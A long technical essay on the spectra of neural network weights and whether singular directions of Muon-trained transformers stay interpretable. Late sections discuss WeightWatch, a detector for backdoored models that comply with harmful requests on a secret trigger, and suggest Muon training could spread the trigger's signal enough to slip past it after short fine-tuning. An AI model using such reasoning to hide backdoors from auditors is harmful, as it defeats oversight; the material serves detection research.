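Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the random redrawing on two GPT-2 models, with average alphas of 3.87 and 4.01. In many layers, new random values had little effect on the model's predictions. The rank correlation between a layer's alpha and the model's performance was −0.04 in the smaller model and −0.13 in the larger one, so alpha was nearly useless for finding which layers mattered. They also found that a power law usually fits the eigenvalues badly, in line with Thamm and colleagues' results.

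Another experiment fixed each layer's singular values so that alpha lay between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12 or between 18 and 20, and trained only the singular directions, much as Pion does. All three groups reached about 90% accuracy, with no meaningful difference between them. At an alpha of 20, a layer's spectrum is nearly flat over its tail, and this did not handicap the networks. But recognizing digits is easy, and fixing the singular values lowered accuracy by about seven points compared with ordinary training, so the test might miss a benefit that appears only when the spectrum can change.

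Networks that began with a higher average alpha also tended to end with a higher one. Those that began between 1 and 3 never learned the task and kept their alpha throughout training, though some of these alphas were in the range considered good. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that trained networks usually have an alpha between 2 and 6 partly because of the common random initializations. An optimizer comparison that also changes the initialization would therefore confound the effects of the two.

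### A comparison that would test the metric

A fair test would train one architecture on one data set from identical starting weights, using SGD, AdamW, Shampoo, Muon, and HTMuon at several values of p. Each optimizer would need its own search over learning rate and weight decay, and several runs of different quality, because a quality metric has to rank models. Models of 60 to 135 million parameters would be enough for a first attempt, since Pang and colleagues saw the clearest differences at that size.

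A comparison of alpha across optimizers should use the same WeightWatcher settings for every matrix and report the cutoff, the number of eigenvalues above it, and the distance between the fit and the data. A second fit to a fixed share of the largest eigenvalues would show whether a difference in alpha depends on the choice of cutoff. The embeddings and output head should be analyzed separately, because Adam usually trains them even in a Muon model.

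Alpha should be compared at equal validation loss as well as at equal steps, and at many checkpoints, because the tail may form at different times under different optimizers. *From Muon to Spectra* proposes another control, SGD with each step rescaled to the Frobenius norm of Muon's. If that run has a heavier tail than the Muon run, the difference comes from the shape of the update rather than its size. Varying the batch size would help show whether heavy tails come from gradient noise or from large noise-free steps, because only tails caused by noise should thin as batches grow.

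Alpha's ranking of models has to be checked both within each optimizer and across optimizers. Suppose three AdamW models have alphas of 3, 3.5 and 4 and losses of 3.40, 3.45 and 3.50, while three Muon models have alphas of 5, 5.5 and 6 and losses of 3.28, 3.33 and 3.38. Within each optimizer, a lower alpha goes with a lower loss, as Martin and Mahoney claimed. But the model with the lowest alpha of the six is an AdamW model with a higher loss than every Muon model. WeightWatcher users would then need a separate reference range for each optimizer. If alpha failed to rank the Muon models even among themselves, changing the range would not fix the problem.

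## Why singular vectors are harder to identify when singular values are close

Alpha summarizes the whole tail of a spectrum, while outliers and top singular directions describe single components and depend on conditions that alpha does not. A singular direction is worth interpreting only if it stays roughly the same under small changes to the matrix, which requires a gap between its singular value and the neighbouring ones. An outlier can be recognized only if the extent of the random bulk is known. Muon may affect both conditions, because its steps act on the whole spectrum at once.

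### How far a perturbation turns a singular vector

Suppose two versions of a weight matrix differ by a small perturbation E. E could come from another hundred training steps, a different order of the training data, or the rounding error from storing the weights in fewer bits. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value changes by more than the spectral norm of E, but no such bound holds for the singular vectors.

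In the earlier example, adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries of the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 turned its singular vectors by about 3 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 1.02 and 1.00 instead, the same 0.1 turns them by about 42 degrees, while the singular values only move to 1.11 and 0.91. For a symmetric 2-by-2 matrix with diagonal entries a > b > 0 and small off-diagonal entries e, the angle θ satisfies

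tan 2θ = 2e / (a − b)

The size of the entries does not matter, only the gap between them.

The Davis-Kahan theorem (1970) generalizes this to eigenvectors of symmetric matrices, and Wedin's theorem (1972) to singular vectors of any matrix. Roughly, both limit the turn to the size of the perturbation divided by the gap. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) proves Wedin's version for the space spanned by the top r singular vectors:

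sin θ ≤ max(‖EᵀU‖, ‖EV‖) / (σᵣ − σᵣ₊₁ − ‖E‖)

U and V hold the original top r output and input singular vectors, and θ is the largest angle by which the space spanned by either set turns. The numerator is at most ‖E‖, and the theorem applies only when ‖E‖ is smaller than the gap.

*A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) gives a simpler limit for a single eigenvector of a symmetric matrix, sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/gap, where the gap is the distance from its eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue in the original matrix. The table applies both limits to the 2-by-2 case with off-diagonal entries of 0.1.

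| Singular values | Actual turn | Wedin's limit | Limit from Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2.9° | 3.0° | 5.7° |
| 1.5 and 1 | 10.9° | 14.5° | 23.6° |
| 1.2 and 1 | 22.5° | none | none |
| 1.02 and 1 | 42.1° | none | none |

These limits cover the worst case, in which E links exactly the two directions in question. Random noise is spread across all directions. A 768-by-768 Gaussian matrix with spectral norm 0.1 has entries of about 0.002 in size, and adding it would turn a singular vector with singular value 1.2 by about 0.4 degrees towards any one singular vector with singular value 1. But if all the other 767 singular values equal 1, these small turns combine to about 10 degrees.

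Singular values inside a random bulk are very close together. If 768 of them lie between 0 and 1.1, their average spacing is 0.0014. A full-rank Muon step at Goyal and Ramkumar's learning rate of 0.05 has entries of about 0.0018, which is larger than that spacing, so a single step can thoroughly mix neighbouring singular vectors. In Olsen and colleagues' model of SGD, singular values repel each other, which prevents exact ties, but the repulsion acts only over distances of about the average spacing. Individual vectors deep in the bulk are therefore close to arbitrary under any optimizer.

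### What survives when singular values are equal

If two singular values both equal σ, the matrix contains the term σ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ). Rotating the input vectors v₁ and v₂ within their plane, and the output vectors u₁ and u₂ by the same angle within theirs, leaves this sum unchanged. Infinitely many pairs of singular vectors are therefore equally valid, and no calculation can identify one as the correct pair.

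When two singular values are close, the plane spanned by their singular vectors can still be well defined. Take a 3-by-3 diagonal matrix with entries 3.02, 3.00 and 1, and add 0.1 to every off-diagonal entry. The top singular vector turns by about 42 degrees, but the plane of the top two tilts by less than 4 degrees, because its tilt depends on the much larger gap between 3.00 and 1.

When all the singular values of a matrix W are equal, every orthonormal set of input directions is a valid set of right singular vectors. W still maps each input v to a single output, Wv, but the SVD gives no reason to examine one input direction before another.

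Comparisons of two matrices should therefore use groups of singular vectors, split at clear gaps between the singular values. If V₁ and V₂ hold the same group from each matrix, the singular values of V₁ᵀV₂ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. These angles don't depend on which vectors the software returns for each group. In the 3-by-3 example they are 0 and 3.8 degrees.

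### Comparing checkpoints and seeds

*Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints of OLMo 2 language models before and after further training on specialized text, such as mathematics or code. The singular values of the weights hardly changed, and restoring the old values in the new matrices did not affect the models' quality, so the adaptation was in the singular vectors. In attention heads, the vectors that changed most had singular values in narrow peaks of the spectrum.

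Many singular values nearly coincide at a peak, so the perturbation bounds allow singular vectors to rotate the most there. Part of the pattern may come from this crowding. Borodin and colleagues score each vector by its largest overlap with any vector of the other checkpoint, which corrects for changes in the vectors' order but not for mixing among them. If 50 vectors in a peak mixed completely, each would score only about 0.35, even if the subspace they span had not changed.

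Borodin and colleagues also tested whether the scores identify the heads that matter, by resetting heads to their earlier state in order of score. Ordering by vector agreement did little better than random ordering. Crowding cannot be the only reason, since the Frobenius norm of the change, which does not involve singular vectors, did no better. When they subtracted the change that the same head undergoes in further training on ordinary text, the new ranking let them reset up to 60% of the heads without a significant loss of quality. The subtraction would also remove much of any crowding effect, because both runs start from the same head. All of these models were trained with AdamW.

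Singular vectors are also hard to compare between models trained from different random seeds. The models' internal coordinates are unrelated, so the raw overlap between their singular vectors is near chance even if the models compute the same thing. Singular values can be compared directly, but comparing subspaces requires first aligning the two models on something they share, such as their activations on the same text.

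### The Marchenko-Pastur bulk

For a random matrix with m rows, n columns (m ≤ n) and independent entries of mean zero and standard deviation s, the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the density of singular values ν. In the form that Staats and colleagues use, it is

p(ν) = (n/m) √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (πτ²ν), with edges ν± = τ(1 ± √(m/n))

where τ = s√n. For such a matrix τ is also the root-mean-square singular value, which makes the edges easy to remember. A square matrix has its upper edge at twice the root-mean-square value and its lower edge at zero. A matrix four times as long as it is wide has its edges at 1.5 times and half that value.

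| Shape (s = 0.02) | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| 768 × 768 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 768 × 3,072 | 0.55 | 1.66 |

The lower edge of the singular value distribution at initialization explains why Staats and colleagues found meaningful small singular values mostly in rectangular matrices. All the singular values of a rectangular matrix start well above zero, so a small one after training can be a sign that training shrank it. A small value is unremarkable in a square matrix, where many start near zero.

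Their outliers also varied by matrix type and block. In all three models they studied, query matrices departed from the curve much more than attention output matrices did. In Pythia, the value matrix had many more outliers in a block near the output than in one near the input. After 1,000 updates, the top directions of every matrix type in one Pythia block already overlapped with the main directions of the data, but the attention output matrix later lost that overlap.

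### Counting outliers

An outlier count is the number of singular values beyond the edges. The largest singular value of a 768-by-768 Gaussian matrix varies by only about half a percent from draw to draw, so random fluctuation is a minor problem, and the choice of s matters more.

Staats and colleagues estimate s from the entries of each matrix, because weight decay had strongly shrunk some of the Llama matrices. Outliers inflate this estimate. If a 768-by-768 matrix has a bulk with s = 0.02 and one singular value of 10, the measured s is 0.024, which raises the upper edge from 1.11 to 1.32. A second, weaker outlier at 1.25 would then not be counted. Fitting s to the bulk alone avoids this.

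*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) instead replaces the formula with a randomized copy of the same matrix. If the randomization shuffles the entries, it destroys their pattern but keeps their values, so any spike that remains must come from a few huge entries or a shared offset. The paper associates such spikes with overfitting.

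Standing above the edge does not guarantee that the vector is accurate. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026) credits Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2012) with the theory of how singular vectors align with a hidden signal. Suppose, as before, that training adds a rank-one piece of strength θ to a square random matrix with singular values between 0 and 2. Above the threshold of θ = 1, the angle between the measured vector and the true one satisfies

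sin(angle) = 1/θ

An outlier at 2.03 (θ = 1.2) has a singular vector 56 degrees away from the learned direction, while one at 4.25 (θ = 4) has a vector about 14 degrees away. An outlier just above the edge therefore shows that something was learned, but its singular vector is a poor estimate of the learned direction.

Singular values inside the bulk can matter too, even though they look random in the Marchenko-Pastur sense. Staats and colleagues trained an image classifier in a "lazy" regime, where the weights stay close to their random start. Removing the smallest 20% of its singular values lowered accuracy significantly, while the same removal barely affected a normally trained network. They also froze the first two layers of a network at their random values and then removed 80% of the total of those layers' singular values. Accuracy fell to chance, while a fully trained network stayed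 at about 50%, because the later layers of the partly frozen network had learned to use small details of a random matrix.

### The random baseline after thousands of full-rank steps

Thamm and colleagues could compare the weights of image classifiers trained with SGD to the Marchenko-Pastur curve because training left most of the initial bulk of singular values intact. Muon's steps have nearly full rank, so they change the bulk as well.

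Independent random orthogonal steps add up to roughly a Gaussian matrix, so they would widen the bulk but keep its shape. Consistent steps are a bigger problem. An example is a 768-by-768 matrix with s = 0.02, updated by 1,000 Muon steps of spectral norm 0.01 without weight decay.

| Steps | Singular values afterwards | Outliers against the initial bulk | Outliers using the matrix's own s |
|---|---|---|---|
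| Independent and random | 0 to 1.28 | about 43 | 0 |
| One direction constant, the rest random | one of 10, the rest 0 to 1.28 | about 44 | 1 |
| The same orthogonal matrix every time | 9.2 to 10.8 | 768 | 0 |

Counting outliers relative to the initial bulk gives dozens of false ones in the first two cases. Using the matrix's own s fixes both, but in the last case it finds no outliers in a matrix that training has completely changed. By this measure, a singular value of a square matrix counts as an outlier only if it exceeds twice the root-mean-square singular value, so a learned flat spectrum has none. The spectrum's shape still shows that the matrix has changed, because a Marchenko-Pastur bulk with that s would run from 0 to 20, and this matrix has no singular values below 9. Outlier counts for Muon weights therefore need to be paired with a test of the bulk's shape.

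Matrices that start at zero, like the output matrices in Goyal and Ramkumar's language model, have no initial bulk at all.

A power law already fits some AdamW weights poorly. Borodin and colleagues found that the spectra of the attention heads in a 1-billion-parameter model initially followed the Marchenko-Pastur curve and had begun to form a power-law tail after 20 billion tokens. By 100 billion tokens, they had outliers and several narrow peaks, which neither the Marchenko-Pastur curve nor a power law describes. The feed-forward matrices stayed closer to a power law throughout.

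Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Muon-trained weights with the Marchenko-Pastur curve. The closest work, *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?*, looks at the momentum instead. It estimates gradient noise from the differences between parts of the same batch and computes the edge where the singular values of pure noise would end. Its optimizer applies this edge to the momentum to choose which directions get a larger step. According to the paper, the edge does not separate signal from noise exactly, and directions below it should not simply be discarded.

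The same idea could provide a baseline for weights. One could train two copies of a model from the same starting weights on different batches and treat the difference between them as noise, though this would overstate the noise if the copies converged to different solutions. A baseline that takes less compute would replay the run with random orthogonal steps, keeping the learning rate schedule, momentum and weight decay. It would give the right width for a bulk of pure noise, but real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than others.

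### When the leading vectors stay identifiable

A flatter spectrum under Muon does not necessarily make the top singular vectors harder to identify, because the bounds depend on absolute gaps, while "flat" usually refers to ratios. Adding 10 to singular values of 10 and 5 gives 20 and 15, which are closer in ratio but still 5 apart. The bounds therefore allow a perturbation of 0.1 to turn their vectors no further than before. They allow more rotation only if the perturbation grows with the weights, as rounding error does.

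Raising the smaller singular values makes the leading singular vectors only slightly harder to identify, as long as the raised values stay well below the largest ones. Suppose one singular value is 5 and Muon raises another from 1 to 3. An off-diagonal perturbation of 0.1 between the two then rotates the leading singular vector by 2.9 degrees instead of 1.4.

The flatness that Wang and colleagues measured does not show whether real matrices look like this, because a few large values barely affect most of their measures. Chen and colleagues plotted the query, key and value spectra of a 0.5-billion-parameter Llama model and describe Muon's as regularized, in contrast to AdamW's. That description applies to the distribution as a whole, and the gaps between the few largest values are hard to see in a histogram.

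The attention matrix with an effective rank of 58 that Beneventano and colleagues reported gives more direct evidence. Its reported nuclear norm and effective rank imply a root-mean-square singular value of about 3.1, so its upper edge is at most 6.2, while its largest singular value is at least 11.3. If those figures are right, this Muon-trained matrix has at least one clear outlier, but they come from a single run and are hard to reconcile with its stated learning rate.

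The timing of the gaps between singular values may matter more than the final spectrum. Under SGD the strongest directions separate first, while under idealized Muon gaps appear only as the weaker directions reach their targets. In the rank-5 example based on Kang and colleagues' target, all five singular values are equal at step 84, so the individual singular vectors are undefined, but the values are well separated by step 283. The leading vectors could therefore be impossible to identify at an early checkpoint of a Muon run but identifiable later.

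## Whether top singular directions remain readable in Muon-trained transformers

A singular vector that is stable under small changes to the matrix may still mean nothing to a person. Researchers interpret singular vectors by listing the words they promote, tracing them from one attention head to another, or removing them and checking what the model can no longer do. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis of a transformer known to be trained with Muon, so we can only predict whether these methods would work on one, and the predictions depend on how the methods work.

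### Listing the words a direction promotes

The simplest way to read an output singular direction is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix and list the highest-scoring words. Each direction gives two lists, because flipping the signs of both singular vectors, u and v, leaves the weight matrix unchanged. In one late head of GPT-2 Medium, Millidge and Black found words about fire at one end of a direction and words about ice at the other.

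They applied the method to feed-forward matrices and to each head's OV matrix, the product of its value and output matrices, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. They labelled 960 directions by hand, the top 40 in each of GPT-2 Medium's 24 feed-forward input matrices, and called a direction readable if roughly 70–80% of its listed words shared a theme. Readability was higher in deeper layers. Across ranks, it was low for the first direction, which mostly separated common words from rare ones, then rose before falling again at later ranks.

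Millidge and Black also had GPT-3 propose a theme for each list and check its own proposal. With this method, GPT-3 labelled about 70–80% of the top 30 directions readable across three sizes of GPT-2, with no decline by rank. They call the disagreement with their own labels a major inconsistency and noticed that GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists.

Their baseline was a random Gaussian matrix, which gave no themes. A harder baseline would be random mixtures of the top 50 trained vectors. If these were as readable as the originals, the themes would belong to the group of vectors and not to any single one. A commenter similarly worried that near-equal singular values would mix the vectors together. The reply was that the singular values in the example head fell roughly exponentially, with no close neighbours, but that argument may not apply to Muon-trained weights.

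*Traveling Words* repeated the projection onto the vocabulary for GPT-2, using both the input and the output vectors. Nine of the twelve heads in the last layer were readable, including one mostly about jobs and industries, but almost none were readable in earlier layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives a possible explanation. The projection assumes that vectors in the middle of the network are in the same space as the output words, which may not be true.

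Davis Brown, who decomposed the weights of image classifiers, also found the top direction less readable than the others. In one network it tended to encode a fur-like texture common to many classes. The readable directions are often just below the top, where singular values are closer together, so a matrix whose largest singular value is a clear outlier may still not be readable.

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes the method for feed-forward matrices, as an alternative that takes less compute than training a second model to interpret the first. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applies it to the output heads of three language models. For each of the top 30 directions, Miyashita takes the 20 highest-scoring words and averages the cosine similarity between their rows in the output matrix.

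| Model | Largest value ÷ second | Second ÷ twentieth | Mean similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.9 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.14 |

Qwen's singular values are the flattest after the first, and most of its directions mix unrelated languages and topics. Near-equal singular values would produce such mixtures, but the three models also differ in training data, vocabulary and size, which could explain the mixing too. GPT-OSS has the lowest score, although Miyashita found distinct themes in its directions, such as software terms and category nouns.

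The score is poorly suited to comparing optimizers because it depends on the singular values. The highest-scoring words on a direction all have a large component along it, and that component is proportional to the singular value. Raising the singular value therefore makes the words look more alike even if their meanings stay the same. A matrix with a flatter spectrum would tend to score lower on its top directions even if those directions were just as meaningful.

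Miyashita's reading might also work perfectly on a Muon-trained model and reveal nothing about Muon, since Adam usually trains the output head.

### Following directions between attention heads

An attention head scores each pair of positions with its QK matrix, Ω = W_QᵀW_K, built from the query and key matrices. If x is the residual stream at the position doing the looking and y at the position it looks at, the score is

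xᵀΩy = σ₁(xᵀu₁)(v₁ᵀy) + σ₂(xᵀu₂)(v₂ᵀy) + …

Each term is large only when x contains u and y contains v, so a singular pair acts like a rule for what to attend to. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) uses these terms to trace how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". Some singular vectors matched word features relevant to the task. The paper also notes that some heads detect whether two positions hold the same word, and that their scores should involve most or all of the singular vectors. Such heads are hard to read this way under any optimizer.

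In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) ask why a singular vector should match a feature. They trained a toy model that stores 20 features in 10 dimensions and has a head that must attend when one feature appears in the query and another in the key. The trained QK matrix had one large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors pointed along those two features.

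They prove a version of this for more general features. Let Σ_X be the sum of xxᵀ over the features x that can appear in the query, and Σ_Y the same for the key. If only the pair x₁, y₁ matters, the trained matrix has rank one, with singular vectors proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁. When the features spread evenly over the space, both sums are multiples of the identity and the singular vectors point exactly along x₁ and y₁.

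In a larger toy model, the head had to respond to 20 pairs with target strengths from 26 down to 7. The features still lined up with singular vectors, the singular values followed the target strengths, and the strongest pairs aligned first.

The theorem describes the trained solution, so an optimizer that reaches the same solution should give the same vectors. The task would then determine the gaps between singular values. If the 20 pairs had equal strengths, no optimizer could make the SVD separate them. Muon may matter more earlier in training, while all the pairs are still growing together. The support from real models is indirect. Franco and colleagues confirmed that a few singular components account for much of an attention score in GPT-2 and Pythia. Alignment predicts this result, but the result does not identify the features.

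Singular directions can also link one attention head to another. A common measure of this link is the composition score, ‖AB‖_F / (‖A‖_F‖B‖_F), where the first head writes with matrix B and the second reads with matrix A. *Talking Heads* (2024) notes that this score is very noisy in larger models and replaces B with one of its singular components. The score then simplifies to ‖Au‖ / ‖A‖_F, where u is the component's output direction. Some heads in GPT-2 scored very high with a single component of another head, which suggests a private channel between them.

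The component's singular value cancels, so the score falls directly when A, the reading matrix, has a flat spectrum, but not when the writing matrix does. GPT-2's QK and OV matrices have rank 64 in a space of 768 dimensions. If one singular value dominates A, a matching direction scores close to 1. If all 64 singular values are equal, every direction that A reads scores 0.125, against about 0.036 for a random direction. The score could still show that two heads are connected, but it would no longer identify a specific channel.

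Muon updates the full query and key matrices, which contain all the heads, rather than each head's QK matrix. In a model shaped like GPT-2 Small, if the singular values within each full matrix were all equal, every head's QK matrix would have 64 equal nonzero singular values. If the largest singular value of each full matrix is at most twice its smallest, the largest of a head's 64 values is at most four times the smallest. The singular values of actual Muon-trained weights vary much more than this, so these cases show the direction of the effect but not its size.

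### Removing and scaling directions

A word list shows what a direction could do, and subtracting the direction's term σuvᵀ from the matrix and running the model tests whether the model uses it. When Millidge and Black removed the fire direction, the model became much less likely to predict "fire" where it fit the prompt, while removing the ice direction made "fire" more likely. Removing a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, which they attribute to processing being spread over many components.

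*Beyond Components* automates the choice of directions. It gives every singular direction in GPT-2 Small a weight between 0 and 1 and trains these weights to preserve the model's predictions while switching off as many directions as possible. The three tasks are identifying who receives an object, continuing with a larger number, and choosing a pronoun. In the table, KL divergence measures how far the predictions moved, with zero meaning no change.

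| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, reduced against full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 8.7% | 0.21 | 70% against 79% | 77% |
| Larger number | 4.8% | 0.23 | not applicable | 33% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 75% against 77% | 86% |

The pronoun result is strong because scaling the relevant directions flipped the model's choice between "he" and "she" every time. The 33% result on the number task is hard to reconcile with the claim that pruning barely affected performance.

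The learned selection did much better than keeping the largest directions or random ones, so the directions a task needs are not just the largest ones. In one head known for copying names, the 1st direction responded to the first token of any text, the 7th separated names from actions, and the 28th marked named entities. The 28th of 64 is in the middle of the spectrum, where neighbouring singular values can be so close that a single direction is hard to identify.

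The study covers one small model, and its masks can rescale the singular directions but not rotate them. If Muon mixed a useful direction with its neighbours, the method would have to keep all of them, and the number of directions per task would appear to rise even though the computation was no more complex.

### Reading the difference that fine-tuning makes

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) computes the SVD of the change in weights from fine-tuning instead of the weights themselves. For each layer, its method, WeightWatch (a different tool from WeightWatcher), keeps the top 20 output directions of the change in the attention output matrix and of the change in the feed-forward output matrix. While the model runs, WeightWatch records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, and it flags any input whose similarity falls outside the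 range seen so far.

The false alarms become rarer as the number of ordinary inputs grows. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has about a 2/n chance of setting a new lowest or highest value on a given direction. With t directions, the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model (1,280 directions), this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of triggered completions and fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged 67% of triggered completions. They attribute this to trigger words that were also common in the ordinary inputs, and detection was much better with other trigger words. On models trained to forget a topic, detection of that topic ranged from 36% to 95%.

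They also compared the directions in three public instruction-tuned models. Qwen had 26 directions about emoji, while OLMo and Llama had one or two each. Qwen used emoji in half of its replies to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. The directions matched the training data less closely than they matched the models' behavior. Political content made up 1.7–3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of its directions were about politics.

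Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others when the method was applied to the raw weights, without subtracting a base model. Subtraction removes everything the two models share, including the random starting weights, so a method that reads weight differences may work better on Muon-trained models than one that reads the weights themselves.

### Reasons to expect weaker readings under Muon

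Several Muon-trained models would suit a first attempt at reading top singular directions, including Moonlight, which Liu and colleagues trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, and Kimi-K2. Researchers have begun to study the internals of Muon-trained networks. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) is about a failure that follows grokking, the late jump from memorizing to generalizing. But no reading of top singular directions has turned up for any of these models, so the arguments below rely on related evidence.

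In a Muon-trained matrix, meaning could spread over many singular directions with nearly equal singular values. If noise completely mixed eight of these directions, a feature that lies along one direction in an Adam-trained matrix would overlap with each of them by only about 0.35, and each direction's word list would blend up to eight themes.

The closest finding is from the circle task of Dragutinović and colleagues, where Muon spread the solution over two attention heads and SGD relied mostly on one. They found the same difference when they repeated the test with a different set of training sequences. However, they argue that Adam also loses SGD's preference for simple solutions, so Muon may differ less from Adam, which is the comparison that matters for language models.

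The weight differences from fine-tuning might also lose their few dominant directions. Kang and colleagues found that the singular values of Muon-trained adapters rise almost in parallel. WeightWatch would keep all eight directions of a rank-8 adapter, so it would lose no information. But it checks them one at a time. If a trigger has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to one clean direction, and that direction is mixed evenly across all eight, the trigger's similarity to each would be about 0.28, which may fall within the normal range.

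### Reasons to expect the readings to survive

A consistent push stands out in the difference between fine-tuned and original weights, even when every step has equal singular values. If a model takes 1,000 Muon steps with a learning rate of 0.001, steps in random directions leave singular values of at most about 0.063, while a direction that every step pushes the same way reaches 1. By the outlier threshold for random matrices, a direction becomes visible once its total exceeds half the random maximum, here 0.032, which would require only about 52% of its pushes to go the same way.

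The same calculation requires 60% after 25 steps, so short runs are harder to read. Momentum raises both requirements. Weight differences from long Muon fine-tuning should therefore stay readable, while those from short runs may not.

The theory of Wang and colleagues gives the most optimistic prediction. If Muon stores rare associations in directions that Adam barely uses, a Muon-trained matrix should have readable directions at ranks where an Adam-trained one has noise. But the SVD cannot separate associations that Muon has made equally strong, so readability would improve only if the rare associations rose above the noise and still differed in strength.

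| Claim about Muon-trained transformers | Status | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are flatter than under Adam | finding | several language models, though far from fully flat |
| Hidden activations use more directions | finding | GPT-2 and a vision transformer, in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* |
| Related rules spread over more heads | finding, toy model only | circle task, compared with SGD |
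| Individual word lists become blends of themes | prediction | perturbation bounds |
| Fine-tuning differences lose their leading directions | prediction | parallel growth in adapters |
| Persistent features still stand out | prediction | random-matrix threshold |
| Readable directions extend to lower ranks | prediction | better recall of rare facts |

Some of these predictions are compatible. A Muon-trained matrix could have a few clearly separated singular values at the top, directions that blur together in the middle, and more meaningful content near the bottom than an Adam-trained matrix. The readable directions in GPT-2 were mostly in the upper middle, so the blurring would affect vocabulary projection most.

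### A test that would decide

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give good reason to distrust a comparison of the number of readable directions in just one Muon model and one Adam model. They built 61 "model organisms", small language models with planted habits such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

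Four interpretability techniques gave very different results depending on how the model had learned its habit. In one technique, a second language model answers questions about the first one's activations. It identified the habit in 41% of cases for directly trained models and 16% for models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The ranking of training methods changed with the habit and the base model. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference.

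Szablewski and colleagues showed that two models can behave alike and still differ greatly in how easily people can interpret them. Their result does not bear directly on singular vectors, because they did not vary the optimizer and they applied their four techniques to activations. A single matched pair of models could give either answer because of its particular architecture or data.

A better test would train two architectures on the same text with AdamW and with Muon, using perhaps five seeds for each and tuning the learning rate for each optimizer. The models should have equal validation loss, since a better model may have more readable weights regardless of its optimizer. Matching is feasible, as lucaslingle's blog post *AdamW or Muon?* tuned both optimizers on models with 1.2 billion parameters and reached losses of 2.516 with AdamW and 2.514 with Muon.

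The next step is to rate word lists from every hidden matrix in bands of rank, for example 1–10, 11–50, 51–200 and the rest. Raters, whether people or a language model, should not know the optimizer or the rank, and should see decoys mixed in with the real lists:

- random vectors in the residual stream, which show how often a rater finds a theme in nothing;
- singular vectors of the same matrix before training, which show what the unembedding matrix contributes by itself;
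- random mixtures of ten neighbouring singular vectors from the trained matrix, which show whether the individual vectors matter.

The mixtures are the most informative of the three. If Adam's singular vectors beat their own mixtures and Muon's do not, then Muon has blurred the individual directions. If Muon's groups still beat random vectors, the meaning is there but the SVD divides it in the wrong way. If they do no better than random vectors, vocabulary projection no longer recovers any signal.

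Word lists need a causal check too. For each direction, one would remove its term from the matrix and measure how much more the model's predictions worsen for the listed words than for other words. Removing the top direction takes away a larger share of an uneven matrix than of a flat one (75% against 25% of the squared norm in the 4-by-4 example), which alone would make Muon's directions look less important. Subtracting the same amount along every direction in both models removes that bias. Random directions are again the baseline. Removing groups of neighbouring directions, as Staats and colleagues did with tenths of the spectrum, would show whether an effect missing for single directions appears for the group.

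Weight differences need a separate experiment, because the optimizers used for pretraining and fine-tuning can each matter. Researchers would plant the same backdoor in Adam-trained and Muon-trained base models, fine-tune copies of each with Adam and with Muon, and make the trigger equally reliable in all four combinations. They would then run WeightWatch on each combination at several lengths of fine-tuning, keeping from 1 to 100 directions. If the Muon runs needed many more directions for the same detection rate, the signal would have spread across more directions. If detection on the Muon runs matched detection on the Adam runs after long fine-tuning but failed after short fine-tuning, the threshold calculation would be roughly right, and auditors would need to know how long a model was fine-tuned before trusting a clean result.
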